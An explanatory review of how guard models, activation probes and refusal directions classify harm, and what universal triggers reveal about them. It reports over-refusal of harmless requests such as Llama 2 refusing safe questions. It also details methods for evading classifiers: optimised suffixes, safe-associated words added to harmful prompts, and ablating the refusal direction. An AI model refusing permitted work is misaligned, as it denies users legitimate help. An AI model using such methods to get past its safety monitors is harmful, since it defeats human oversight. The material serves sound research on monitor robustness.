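# What universal triggers reveal about the features safety classifiers use

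## Guard models, probes, refusal directions and universal triggers

A safety classifier is any component of an AI system that classifies text as harmful or harmless. Companies that deploy large language models use these classifiers to block dangerous requests, stop bad answers before they reach the user, and flag when an AI agent starts doing something harmful. A universal trigger is a short text that changes a model's decision on many different inputs. For example, adding the same few words to hundreds of unrelated requests might change the classification from "harmful" to "harmless" for most of them. The meaning of any single request cannot explain this effect, so the trigger must act on something the classifier relies on generally. This is why researchers use triggers to study classifiers as well as to attack them.

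Researchers still disagree about which features safety classifiers use. Classifiers may recognise words and phrasings that were associated with the label "harmful" in their training data. Perhaps language models do represent harm internally, and a trigger only stops the verdict from depending on that representation. Or classifiers may learn cues that carry meaning but are the wrong ones for judging harm.

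### Guard models

A guard model is a separate model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) introduced a design in *Llama Guard* that many later guard models follow. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Meta language model on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses, which Meta's in-house red team had labelled by hand. The guard's input has four parts: guidelines with numbered categories of harm, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The guard first outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the text is unsafe, a second line lists the categories it violates. The probability of "unsafe" as the first word also serves as a score, so an operator can set the threshold for blocking.

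*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses the question of how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running computer program, as an example of a request that sounds violent but is harmless. A guard model receives the question together with its guidelines on violence, weapons, crime and so on, and should output "safe". Prompts and responses need separate verdicts. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning.

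Later guard models add to this design. *WildGuard* (2024) adds a third task, deciding whether a response is a refusal. The models in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) have a middle label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. One version gives a verdict at every step as the response is generated, and flags the response only when two steps in a row are unsafe or controversial. A guard's size affects how much it costs to run. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) puts current guard models at one to nine billion parameters, though *SalamahBench* (2026) lists a Qwen3Guard version with 0.6 billion. Guards also use different harm categories, which makes their scores hard to compare.

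*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that guard models have become a standard layer in deployed systems. It also describes a design problem that recurs throughout this subject, which is that a guard that relies on keywords catches many unsafe prompts but also blocks many harmless users.

### Inside the network

The other safety classifiers work from the inside of a language model, so some anatomy is necessary. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position there is one running vector, the residual stream, and a layer changes it only by adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

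$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as the previous layer left it and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step. Because everything is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component contributed to the final vector.

The attention step consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. For each token, it assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and brings in a mixture of their contents in those proportions. The weights add up to one, so a head that puts more weight on one stretch of text has less left for the rest. This makes attention hijacking possible, in which a trigger draws weight away from the request. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum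 of the residual stream, applies a simple nonlinear function and writes the result back.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers look instead for directions, which are fixed vectors in the space of activations (the network's internal numbers on a given input). Multiplying the residual stream by a direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a number that measures how strongly the stream points in that direction.

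Chat software wraps every request in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the request to mark that the assistant's turn comes next. Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the tokens after the request can use information from all of it. The model produces the first word of its answer from the last of these tokens. Together they form the readout position, where the decision is read from the activations.

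### Probes and the model's own refusal

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. In its simplest form, for a yes-or-no question, it computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Run on the question about the Python process, the probe takes the vector at, say, the readout position and produces a number. If that number is 0.08 and the threshold is 0.5, the verdict is "harmless". The probe never sees the word "kill". It sees only what the network has made of the sentence by that point, and whether this is an advantage depends on what the network has made of it.

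Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds at which layer, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how they turned them into safety monitors. Probes are attractive because they reuse computation that the model already performs, so they cost about a millionth as much as running a second language model as a monitor, according to *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026). In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in recordings of AI agents at work that were not in its training data. The researchers had set its threshold to flag at most 5% of the benign recordings in a validation set.

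Finally, the model that answers the user can decline. Its decision shows in the first words of the reply, not in a separate score. Asked about the Python process, a well-calibrated model explains the command, while a badly calibrated one apologises and lectures on violence. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) adopts a common definition of this fault, over-refusal, as giving no helpful response although a safe and plausible answer exists. The term also covers guard models that flag harmless text.

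### The refusal direction

Refusal looks like a complicated behaviour, since models decline for many reasons and in many words. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that in 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, one direction was enough to control most of it. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each group, and subtracted:

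$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x).$$

This difference of means gives one candidate vector for each layer and each token of the readout position. Using a small validation set, they kept the candidate that best switched refusal off and on while least disturbing the model's other behaviour.

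The researchers turned refusal off by ablation. They scaled the vector $r$ to length one, giving $\hat{r}$, and applied $h' = h - \hat{r}(\hat{r}\cdot h)$ at every layer and position, which removes the part of each activation $h$ that points along $\hat{r}$. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions then complied with many of them. To turn refusal on, the researchers added $r$ to the activations at a single layer, and the models began to refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B, a small Google model, normally listed three health benefits of yoga when asked, but with $r$ added it refused, saying that yoga can strain the body and could be dangerous.

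The intervention is fairly specific. After Arditi and colleagues edited the weights to remove the direction permanently, the largest model of each family stayed within 1.5 points of its old score on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic, though scores on a test of truthfulness dropped by 1.0 to 3.5 points. However, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) but only 22.6% with its default one, so something besides this direction can keep the model refusing.

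The method has an ambiguity that recurs in later work. The formula contrasts harmful with harmless requests, but the selection step favours vectors that affect refusal. The chosen vector might therefore represent "I should decline", "this is dangerous", or neither. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this and use "refusal direction" only to describe what the vector does. It is also not the only such vector. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, yet steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. *Minionese* (2026) summarises other findings that whole families of directions can control refusal and that a separate harmfulness direction appears at the end of the instruction.

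### Universal triggers

The formal definition of a universal trigger is short. In the notation of Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, it is the text $t$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\big[\,L(f(x;t),\, \hat{y})\,\big].$$

Here $D$ is a dataset of inputs, $f$ is the model, $(x;t)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger $t$ attached at the start or end, and $\hat{y}$ is the output the trigger is meant to produce. The loss $L$ is small when the model gives that output and large otherwise.

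Averaging the loss over the dataset makes the trigger universal. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the chosen output, a text that brings that probability to 0.9 on every input has an average loss of about 0.11. A text that brings it to 0.999 on half the inputs and leaves it at 0.01 on the rest has an average loss of about 2.30. The first text has a much lower loss, although the second is more effective on the inputs where it works. The formula doesn't require the text to make sense or explain why one text achieves a lower loss than another.

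Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) introduced universal triggers for language in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, and also asked why they worked. One of their tasks was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The models got about 90% of the "follows" cases right. Adding one well-chosen word to the front of the second sentence reduced accuracy on those cases to between 0.03% and 1.5%, depending on the word and the model.

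They then computed each word's pointwise mutual information with each label in the training data, which measures how much more often the word and label occur together than chance would predict. The trigger words were among those most strongly associated with the label they produced. Such words are lexical cues, meaning that they tend to occur with a label in the training data whatever the text means. The researchers also chose words highly associated with "contradiction" and put them in front of sentences, and accuracy on "follows" cases dropped below 4%. Because they chose these words using only the training data, this is strong evidence that the model relied on lexical cues.

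The same explanation did not hold for their reading-comprehension task, in which a model picks out the passage of a paragraph that answers a question. Some trigger words were statistically associated with the right kind of answer, but others never occurred near one in the data, and triggers that the researchers assembled from high-association words barely beat a simple baseline. Shuffling a trigger's words usually weakened it, so order mattered too. A more informative experiment cut each question down to its question word. With only "who", "when" or "where" left, the triggers succeeded every time, and with "why" they succeeded 96% of the time. The models were choosing whatever looked like an answer of the right type. Looking like the right type of answer is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training data without being what the label is about, and it is more abstract than a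 single word. The first study of triggers therefore supports more than one account of what they exploit, though in models far smaller and simpler than today's.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended universal triggers to chat models. Its automated search method, GCG, produced optimised suffixes, which are usually unreadable strings added to the end of a request. These suffixes suppress refusal across many requests, and in some cases they also work on commercial chatbots that were not used in the search.

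### Harmless prompts that sound alarming

Triggers make harmful text pass as harmless. The opposite error, flagging harmless text as harmful, is just as informative, and two test collections measure it. Röttger and colleagues wrote one of them, XSTest, by hand. It has 250 safe questions, in ten groups of 25, that use the vocabulary of unsafe requests. Some use words with two meanings, or figures of speech such as killing time. Others have a harmless target (weeds in a garden) or a harmless setting (a video game), or ask for the definition of a crime. XSTest also has 200 unsafe questions that differ from the safe ones as little as possible, such as "kill a person" instead of "kill a Python process", so a classifier that only counted alarming words could not do well on both sets.

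In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Mistral's small model refused hardly any, but it also complied with most of the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words, and suspect that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe contexts during safety training. They could not check this because the training data were not public. One of their observations doesn't fit well with a purely word-based explanation. When asked how to kill someone in a video game, Llama 2 mentioned the game in its reply but still refused, so the context affected the reply without preventing the refusal.

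Relying on particular words can also distort measurements of refusal. Many studies count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", which can mislabel replies that use the phrase for another reason. When a user asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, it began by offering condolences, and the phrase-matching script recorded a refusal.

By the time of OR-Bench, XSTest had become too easy, with Llama 3 70B answering nearly all of its safe questions properly. Cui and colleagues automated the writing of test prompts for OR-Bench. A lightly restricted model produced toxic requests in ten categories and rewrote each into several borderline but safe ones, and three other language models voted on which rewrites were safe. OR-Bench contains 80,000 safe prompts, a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that agree to everything. Across 32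 models, those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

The hard subset contains prompts that at least three leading models had refused, so high refusal rates on it partly reflect how the prompts were selected. The judges also made the error under study. They flagged some safe prompts because of keywords, so the researchers had another model answer those prompts and based the judgment on the answers instead. They estimate that if 10% of the rewrites were toxic before the vote, about 1.8% of the accepted prompts would still be toxic.

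### Scoring a classifier with the AUC

Guard models and probes give scores, and a common measure of how well those scores separate harmful texts from harmless ones is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). For each threshold, the curve plots the share of harmful texts caught against the share of harmless texts flagged. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

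Suppose a classifier gives three harmful texts scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless texts scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful texts at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all three harmless ones, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two. The harmful text therefore scores higher in eight of the nine harmful-harmless pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.89. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches two of the three harmful texts and wrongly flags one harmless text.

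A trigger might halve the score of any text that contains it. If all six texts contain the trigger, their order doesn't change and the AUC stays at 0.89, but no text reaches the threshold, so the classifier flags none of them. If only the harmful texts contain it, as in a real attack, they score 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, while the harmless texts still score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful texts then score higher in four of the nine pairs and tie in one, which counts as half, so the AUC falls to 0.5. An AUC reported under attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which texts contained the trigger and where the threshold was set.

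### Present, readable and used

A probe can separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly even if the model refuses for some reason other than what the probe found. People often confuse three different claims here, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about harm | Probing, with a control for what the probe could learn from noise |
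| A given classifier can read that information | Performance on held-out texts |
| The verdict depends on it | Intervention, by ablation or activation patching |

The control in the first row matters because a flexible enough probe can fit almost any labels. Barez and colleagues describe a standard remedy, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels has found something in the activations if it scores 55% on random ones, but it may only have memorised the labels if it scores 93%. Low accuracy doesn't show that the information is absent either, because a weak probe can miss information that is there in a more tangled form.

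Information can be present without a particular classifier being able to use it, and only testing on texts from outside the training set can show whether it can. The best test texts come from a different source, since a probe may have learned only that the harmful examples in its own dataset were longer. For a monitor, passing this test may be enough, because it can detect a behaviour without explaining it. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers studied a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The researchers built a probe from pairs of answers to generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and the probe detected the triggered state with an AUC above 0.99.

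Whether the verdict depends on the information is a further matter. A model's activations might record that a request is in French, and a probe might read the language off new requests without a mistake, while the decision to refuse took no account of language at all. Only changing the activations can show dependence. Ablation removes a component and tests whether the verdict needs it. Activation patching copies internal activations from one run into another, for instance from a harmful request into a harmless one, and measures how far the output moves. If $M$ is some measure of the output, such as the model's leaning towards refusal, the effect of the patched part $S$ on input $x$ is

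$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big),$$

with $\tilde{h}_S$ for the activations brought in from the other run.

Interventions can mislead too. An ablation that changes nothing may have missed a second copy of the same information elsewhere in the network, and one that changes a great deal may have disturbed several features at once. The direction that Arditi and colleagues found passes this third test, because adding or removing it changes what the models do, but their result doesn't establish what the direction represents.

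## The case that safety classifiers recognise words and phrasing

Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal, but it might respond only to alarming words. The same may be true of guard models and probes. Training adjusts a classifier until its outputs match the labels, using any feature that helps. If "steal" and "step-by-step" occur almost only in the harmful examples, a classifier that has learned those expressions scores as well as one that has learned what makes a request harmful, and the expressions are much easier to learn. On this view, a universal trigger works by supplying wording associated with the label "safe", much as the trigger words of Wallace and colleagues were associated with the labels they produced.

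### Cues in the data

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that much safety research relies on. They counted the most frequent words, word pairs and word triples, and found that expressions with openly sinister connotations dominate. Some are sinister by nature, such as "commit identity theft", while others consist of neutral words, such as "without getting caught". Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely write like this, because they want to avoid notice.

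The requests also repeat one another. Golchin and Wetter converted each request into a vector that summarises its meaning and compared the vectors. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-identical partner, at a similarity of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at that threshold, though its GSM8K counterpart had only 3.5%. Repetition on AdvBench's scale inflates the score of any classifier trained on one part of the collection and tested on the rest, because many test requests have a near-copy in the training part. When Golchin and Wetter removed the cues from the requests but kept the intent, all ten models they tested refused far less often.

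Before counting, they had filtered out verbs like "write", "generate" and "create", reasoning that these merely tell a model to do something. But in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found that these verbs are among the words that go with the label "harmful" in WildGuard's training data, much of which a language model had written. Harmful prompts in that data tend to be commands, such as to write a blog post that shames a teenager, while safe prompts tend to be questions, such as how to crush the competition and come out on top. The five strongest cues for "safe" were the question mark and the words "I", "What", "How" and "can".

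Tasawong and colleagues ranked the words by local mutual information,

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)},$$

where $w$ is a word and $y$ a label. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information that Wallace and colleagues used. Multiplying it by $p(w,y)$, the frequency with which word and label occur together, favours common words. Suppose that half of all the words in a dataset stand in harmful prompts. A rare word that makes up 0.01% of the text and occurs only in harmful prompts gets $0.0001 \times \log 2$, or about 0.00007. A common verb with three quarters of its occurrences in harmful prompts, where it accounts for 1% of the whole text, gets $0.01 \times \log 1.5$, or about 0.004, which is nearly sixty times as much. The measure therefore picks out routine verbs and question words that a human reader would hardly notice, and a classifier meets those in almost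 every prompt.

### Guard models when the vocabulary shifts

Tasawong and colleagues also tested whether guard models use the cues in the data. From the hundred words most associated with "harmful", they made random strings of 1 to 100 words and gave them to two guards, WildGuard and NemoGuard. The strings contained no request, so the researchers expected a guard that classified them by meaning to output "safe". Both guards generally flagged more strings as the number of words grew, and more than when the words were drawn at random from the guard's vocabulary.

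This test is weaker than it looks, because a list of a hundred alarming words is not clearly harmless and a cautious human moderator might flag it too. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), a study of refusal cues in guard models, notes that adding so many words may change what a prompt means.

The second test is closer to a universal trigger. Tasawong and colleagues added words associated with "safe" to 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench, again choosing the words from the training statistics alone. As they added more words, the number of prompts that passed rose to 20 for WildGuard and 135 for NemoGuard. Judging by the guards' ordinary scores on OR-Bench, about 5 and 40 of those prompts would have passed anyway. The added words therefore reduced the share of harmful prompts caught by roughly two percentage points for WildGuard and about fourteen for NemoGuard. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues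 used a similar method to choose a single word that brought a model's accuracy on one class below 4%. Word statistics still affect modern guards, but much less, and they don't come near to explaining a trigger that works on most requests.

Tasawong and colleagues then compared six guard models on six public benchmarks. For WildGuard, whose training data are public, they also measured the shares of safe-associated and harmful-associated words in each prompt. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

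| Prompts | Safe prompts: safe / harmful words | Harmful prompts: safe / harmful words | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0% / 16.5% | 9.6% / 34.4% | | |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% / 27.6% | 10.6% / 34.7% | 92.6% | 85.1% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% / 29.8% | 18.4% / 28.3% | 39.9% | 99.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 7.3% / 26.3% | 7.4% / 24.7% | 58.2% | 95.8% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% / 23.8% | 8.5% / 30.5% | 57.4% | 91.2% |
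| XSTest | 29.4% / 13.2% | 36.2% / 13.5% | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% / 31.2% | 2.5% / 34.3% | 68.8% | 99.0% |

Safe prompts in OR-Bench use nearly the same vocabulary as harmful prompts in the training data, and most of WildGuard's flags on that benchmark are false alarms. Safe prompts in XSTest use the vocabulary of safe training prompts, and almost all of WildGuard's flags there are correct. Tasawong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that WildGuard relies on keywords even when they are misleading. The other benchmarks only partly support this interpretation. WildGuardTest's safe prompts have the second-highest share of safe-associated words, after XSTest's, and WildGuard's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) is also second highest there. But among the remaining four benchmarks, precision falls from 68.8% to 39.9% as the share of safe-associated words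 rises from 3.7% to 14.6%, the opposite of what the interpretation predicts. Precision also depends on how many safe prompts a benchmark contains, so it is an imperfect measure of reliance on keywords.

The XSTest row also contains evidence against the keyword explanation. In XSTest's harmful prompts, 36.2% of the words are safe-associated and 13.5% are harmful-associated, so by this measure they look like safe training prompts. A guard that only added up these keywords would let nearly all of them through. WildGuard caught 91.5%, and if the test used all 450 of XSTest's prompts, it raised only about three false alarms. Rarer words outside the two lists may have helped, but XSTest's safe and harmful questions share alarming words by design, so WildGuard must have used something about how the words combine.

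Finally, Tasawong and colleagues tried to subtract the influence of keywords from the guard's verdict. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys the sentence but keeps the vocabulary, and computed

$$f_{\mathrm{CFI}}(X) = f(X) - \alpha\,\lambda\, f(\mathrm{do}(X)),$$

where $f(X)$ is the guard's raw output for the prompt, $f(\mathrm{do}(X))$ is its output for the shuffled version, $\lambda$ depends on the share of keywords in the prompt, and $\alpha$ sets how much to subtract. If vocabulary were only a source of mistakes, subtracting it should have improved both precision and recall. With harmful-associated words at full strength ($\alpha = 1$), average precision rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. With safe-associated words, recall rose to 95.0% and precision fell to 65.1%. Moving the guard's threshold up or down would have a similar effect. The researchers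 concluded that "merely minimizing shortcut influence is insufficient" and that a guard also has to learn the features that it should be using. Another reason for the trade-off is that the words carry real information. People who ask for something harmful do tend to mention it.

### Probes on familiar and unfamiliar datasets

The best-known version of the case concerns probes, which might be expected to rely less on wording because they read activations after the network has processed the whole sentence. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe read the last layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. For each probe, they combined one dataset of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts and held out a fifth of the examples for testing.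 Test accuracy exceeded 98% for every model and every pair of datasets, consistent with earlier studies.

The researchers then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On Dolly, another harmless collection, the probes classified 79% to 95% of prompts correctly. On new harmful collections they missed most requests, catching between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench. Larger models didn't help, and the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, trained with ForbiddenQuestions, caught only 0.5% of HarmBench requests.

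Nearly all of the errors are harmful prompts classified as harmless. This may be because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, though Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. A probe could have separated the two datasets by learning to classify questions as harmful, and it would then classify AdvBench's commands as harmless. In WildGuard's training data, questions are instead associated with harmless prompts.

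These figures are accuracies at a fixed threshold. Unlike an AUC, they can't distinguish a probe that no longer ranks inputs correctly from one whose scores have all dropped.

The first of the paper's three main studies compared the probes with naive Bayes, a decades-old method that sees only word counts. It computes

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid x)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_{w} n_w(x)\,\log\frac{P(w \mid \text{harmful})}{P(w \mid \text{harmless})},$$

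where $n_w(x)$ is the number of times the word or short phrase $w$ occurs in prompt $x$. Each word shifts the verdict by a fixed amount, whatever stands next to it. If "kill" were twenty times as common in harmful prompts and "Python" five times as common in harmless ones, the question about killing a Python process would come out as harmful at odds of four to one, with the other words neutral and both classes equally frequent. On the familiar datasets, this method reached accuracies between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

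The comparison shows that word counts were enough to solve the task, but not that the probes relied on them, since different methods can score equally well on an easy task. The naive Bayes models were also tested only on the familiar data, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would have failed on the same unfamiliar prompts as the probes.

In a later check in the paper, probes on a model's first layer were already 94% to 98% accurate on the familiar data. The network has done very little processing at that point, which adds to the suspicion that the probes recognise words and phrasing. Safety training made little difference. Probes on models trained only to predict text, and not to refuse, were just as accurate on familiar data, and their accuracy collapsed in the same way on unfamiliar data.

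### Removing the harm and keeping the sentence

In the second study, Wang and colleagues changed the meaning of prompts but kept their form. They asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request with innocent words that sounded or looked similar, and to keep the same grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless, depending on the model and the datasets. The researchers also tried two other kinds of classifier, including a small neural network, on one of the models, and these classified about 23% to 30% of the cleaned prompts correctly.

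In the third study, GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts, changing the sentence patterns but keeping the new innocent meaning. The share of correct verdicts on AdvBench and HarmBench rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. Since the meaning stayed the same, only the change in phrasing can account for the rise, which makes this the paper's best evidence that sentence patterns affected the verdict.

Even so, the recovery may not mean that the probes respond to content. In the earlier tests, they tended to label unfamiliar text as harmless, including most of HarmBench when they had not been trained on it. A probe that does this would also classify reworded innocent prompts correctly, because they no longer resemble its harmful training examples. Rewording the original harmful prompts in the same way would separate the two explanations. If the probes still flagged them, the good scores on innocent prompts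 would reflect some sensitivity to content.

Wang and colleagues also ran the probes on the safe questions in XSTest, which contain alarming words in harmless settings. The probes classified between 40% and 80% of these questions as harmful, so particular words mattered as well as sentence patterns. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar fault in probes that score streaming text. These probes often flag harmless biology prompts because a few technical terms raise the score.

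The paper's evidence does not show that the models have no grasp of harm. When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of the models classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in four collections correctly. Wang and colleagues infer that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because word counts also separate these collections well, and a model that reacted to alarming words would have done well on them too. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts would have been a harder test.

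The researchers also used principal component analysis to plot the activations along the directions in which they vary most. Harmful prompts and their cleaned versions fell into the same clusters, while prompts from other datasets formed clusters of their own. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that structure shapes the activations more than meaning does. However, the activations could encode harm along a direction that contributes too little to the overall variation to show up in the plot, and a suitable probe could still detect it perfectly.

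### When a score falls below one half

Another way to test for reliance on words is to remove them. *The Illusion of Intent*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applied this test to probes for malicious intent on several language models. Removing the words that best predicted the label reduced the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper describes such probes as sophisticated keyword counters.

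The fall shows that the probes depended on those words. But an AUROC below 0.10 means the ranking has reversed, whereas 0.5 would suggest that the information was missing. Harmless texts now outscore harmful ones in at least about nine of ten pairs. Reversing the probe's scores would give an AUROC above 0.90, so the ablated texts still differ in a way that tracks the label, and the scores still reflect that difference.

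For example, suppose a probe adds three points if a text contains an alarming word and one point for each technical term. Every harmful text has an alarming word and one technical term, so it scores four. Every harmless text has two technical terms, so it scores two. The probe ranks the texts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If the alarming words are removed, the harmful texts score one, the harmless texts still score two, and the AUROC falls to 0. The technical terms always gave the harmless texts more points, but the alarming words outweighed them.

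A reversal this large suggests that the ablation changed the two classes differently, but it does not show whether the activations still contain information about intent. A new probe trained on the ablated texts would test this better. If that probe did well on texts from other sources, something besides the removed words would have to distinguish the classes.

Ablations are also limited in what they can show when words alone determine the label. *ObserverBench* (2026), a collection of tests for methods that estimate what goes on inside a network, dropped a safety test for this reason. The test required a classifier to distinguish unsafe assistance from harmless discussion of the same security topic. A probe solved it, but so did a text-only baseline built on word counts. Removing the directions associated with words removed the signal by construction, so the result would have been the same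 whether the probe used a representation of safety or the vocabulary.

### Telling the datasets apart

The main objection to this line of evidence is that the probes may simply have learned to tell two datasets apart. In their probing experiments, Wang and colleagues took all the harmful training prompts from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another. Any feature that distinguishes the datasets, such as a common verb, a typical length or a habit of punctuation, therefore also predicts the label.

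This would explain most of what Wang and colleagues found. The probes did well on familiar data because the test prompts came from the same two sources. They failed on new datasets, which resembled the harmful source no more than the harmless one. They flagged the innocent request about bread because it still resembled an AdvBench prompt, and stopped flagging it once GPT-4o had reworded it.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how large this problem is with 18 datasets and 105,000 prompts. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. Linear classifiers could tell from a Llama model's activations which dataset a prompt came from, with 86% to 97% accuracy depending on the layer and on how Fomin represented the activations. The usual test, which mixes all the datasets and splits them at random, gave probes on four models an AUC above 0.99. Fomin then tested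 the probes on each dataset in turn after training them on the others, and the AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points, to between 0.83 and 0.92.

A fall of that size is serious, particularly because it was uneven. For one dataset of attacks on AI agents, the detection rate was 98.9% on a Llama model and 0% on a small Qwen model. But an AUC of 0.83 to 0.92 on unseen datasets is still much better than the near-total failure that Wang and colleagues reported. Fomin's probes were trained on many sources instead of two, so patterns specific to one source could not separate the classes. The two papers also use different metrics. At a fixed threshold, Fomin's probe on the Llama model caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench.

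The experiments don't fully establish that dataset cues cause the drop. Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time. This identified 14 features that were useful only when particular datasets were in the training mix. Deleting all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Removing the 16 directions that best identified a prompt's source lowered performance on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that reveal a prompt's source therefore overlap with those that help to judge it, and Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Performance also dropped on datasets that contain both classes. On one that was half malicious and half harmless, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

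The objection discredits the probes as detectors of harm, at least those trained on two sources. It also supports part of the case, since the patterns peculiar to a dataset are largely words and phrasing. But a poor probe doesn't show that the model has no representation of harm. Suppose someone trained a probe to separate insults from compliments, and all the insults were in French and all the compliments in English. The probe would probably learn to detect French. That wouldn't show that the model couldn't recognise an insult, because the training never required the probe to look for one. Similarly, the experiments show that a particular classifier failed to read harm from the activations, not that the information was absent.

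Later work on probes has taken the warning seriously. *Prompted to Discriminate* tests every probe on datasets left out of its training, and states that it has not proved its probes detect harmfulness itself. It found that appending a short instruction to classify the prompt improved detection by up to about four AUC points. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain can't come from alarming words in the instruction. Other recent probes, including those in *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), do better than a text-only baseline on data from new sources. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) finds a clear advantage over such a baseline on XSTest, but a much smaller one on prompts by other authors.

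### Training on matched pairs

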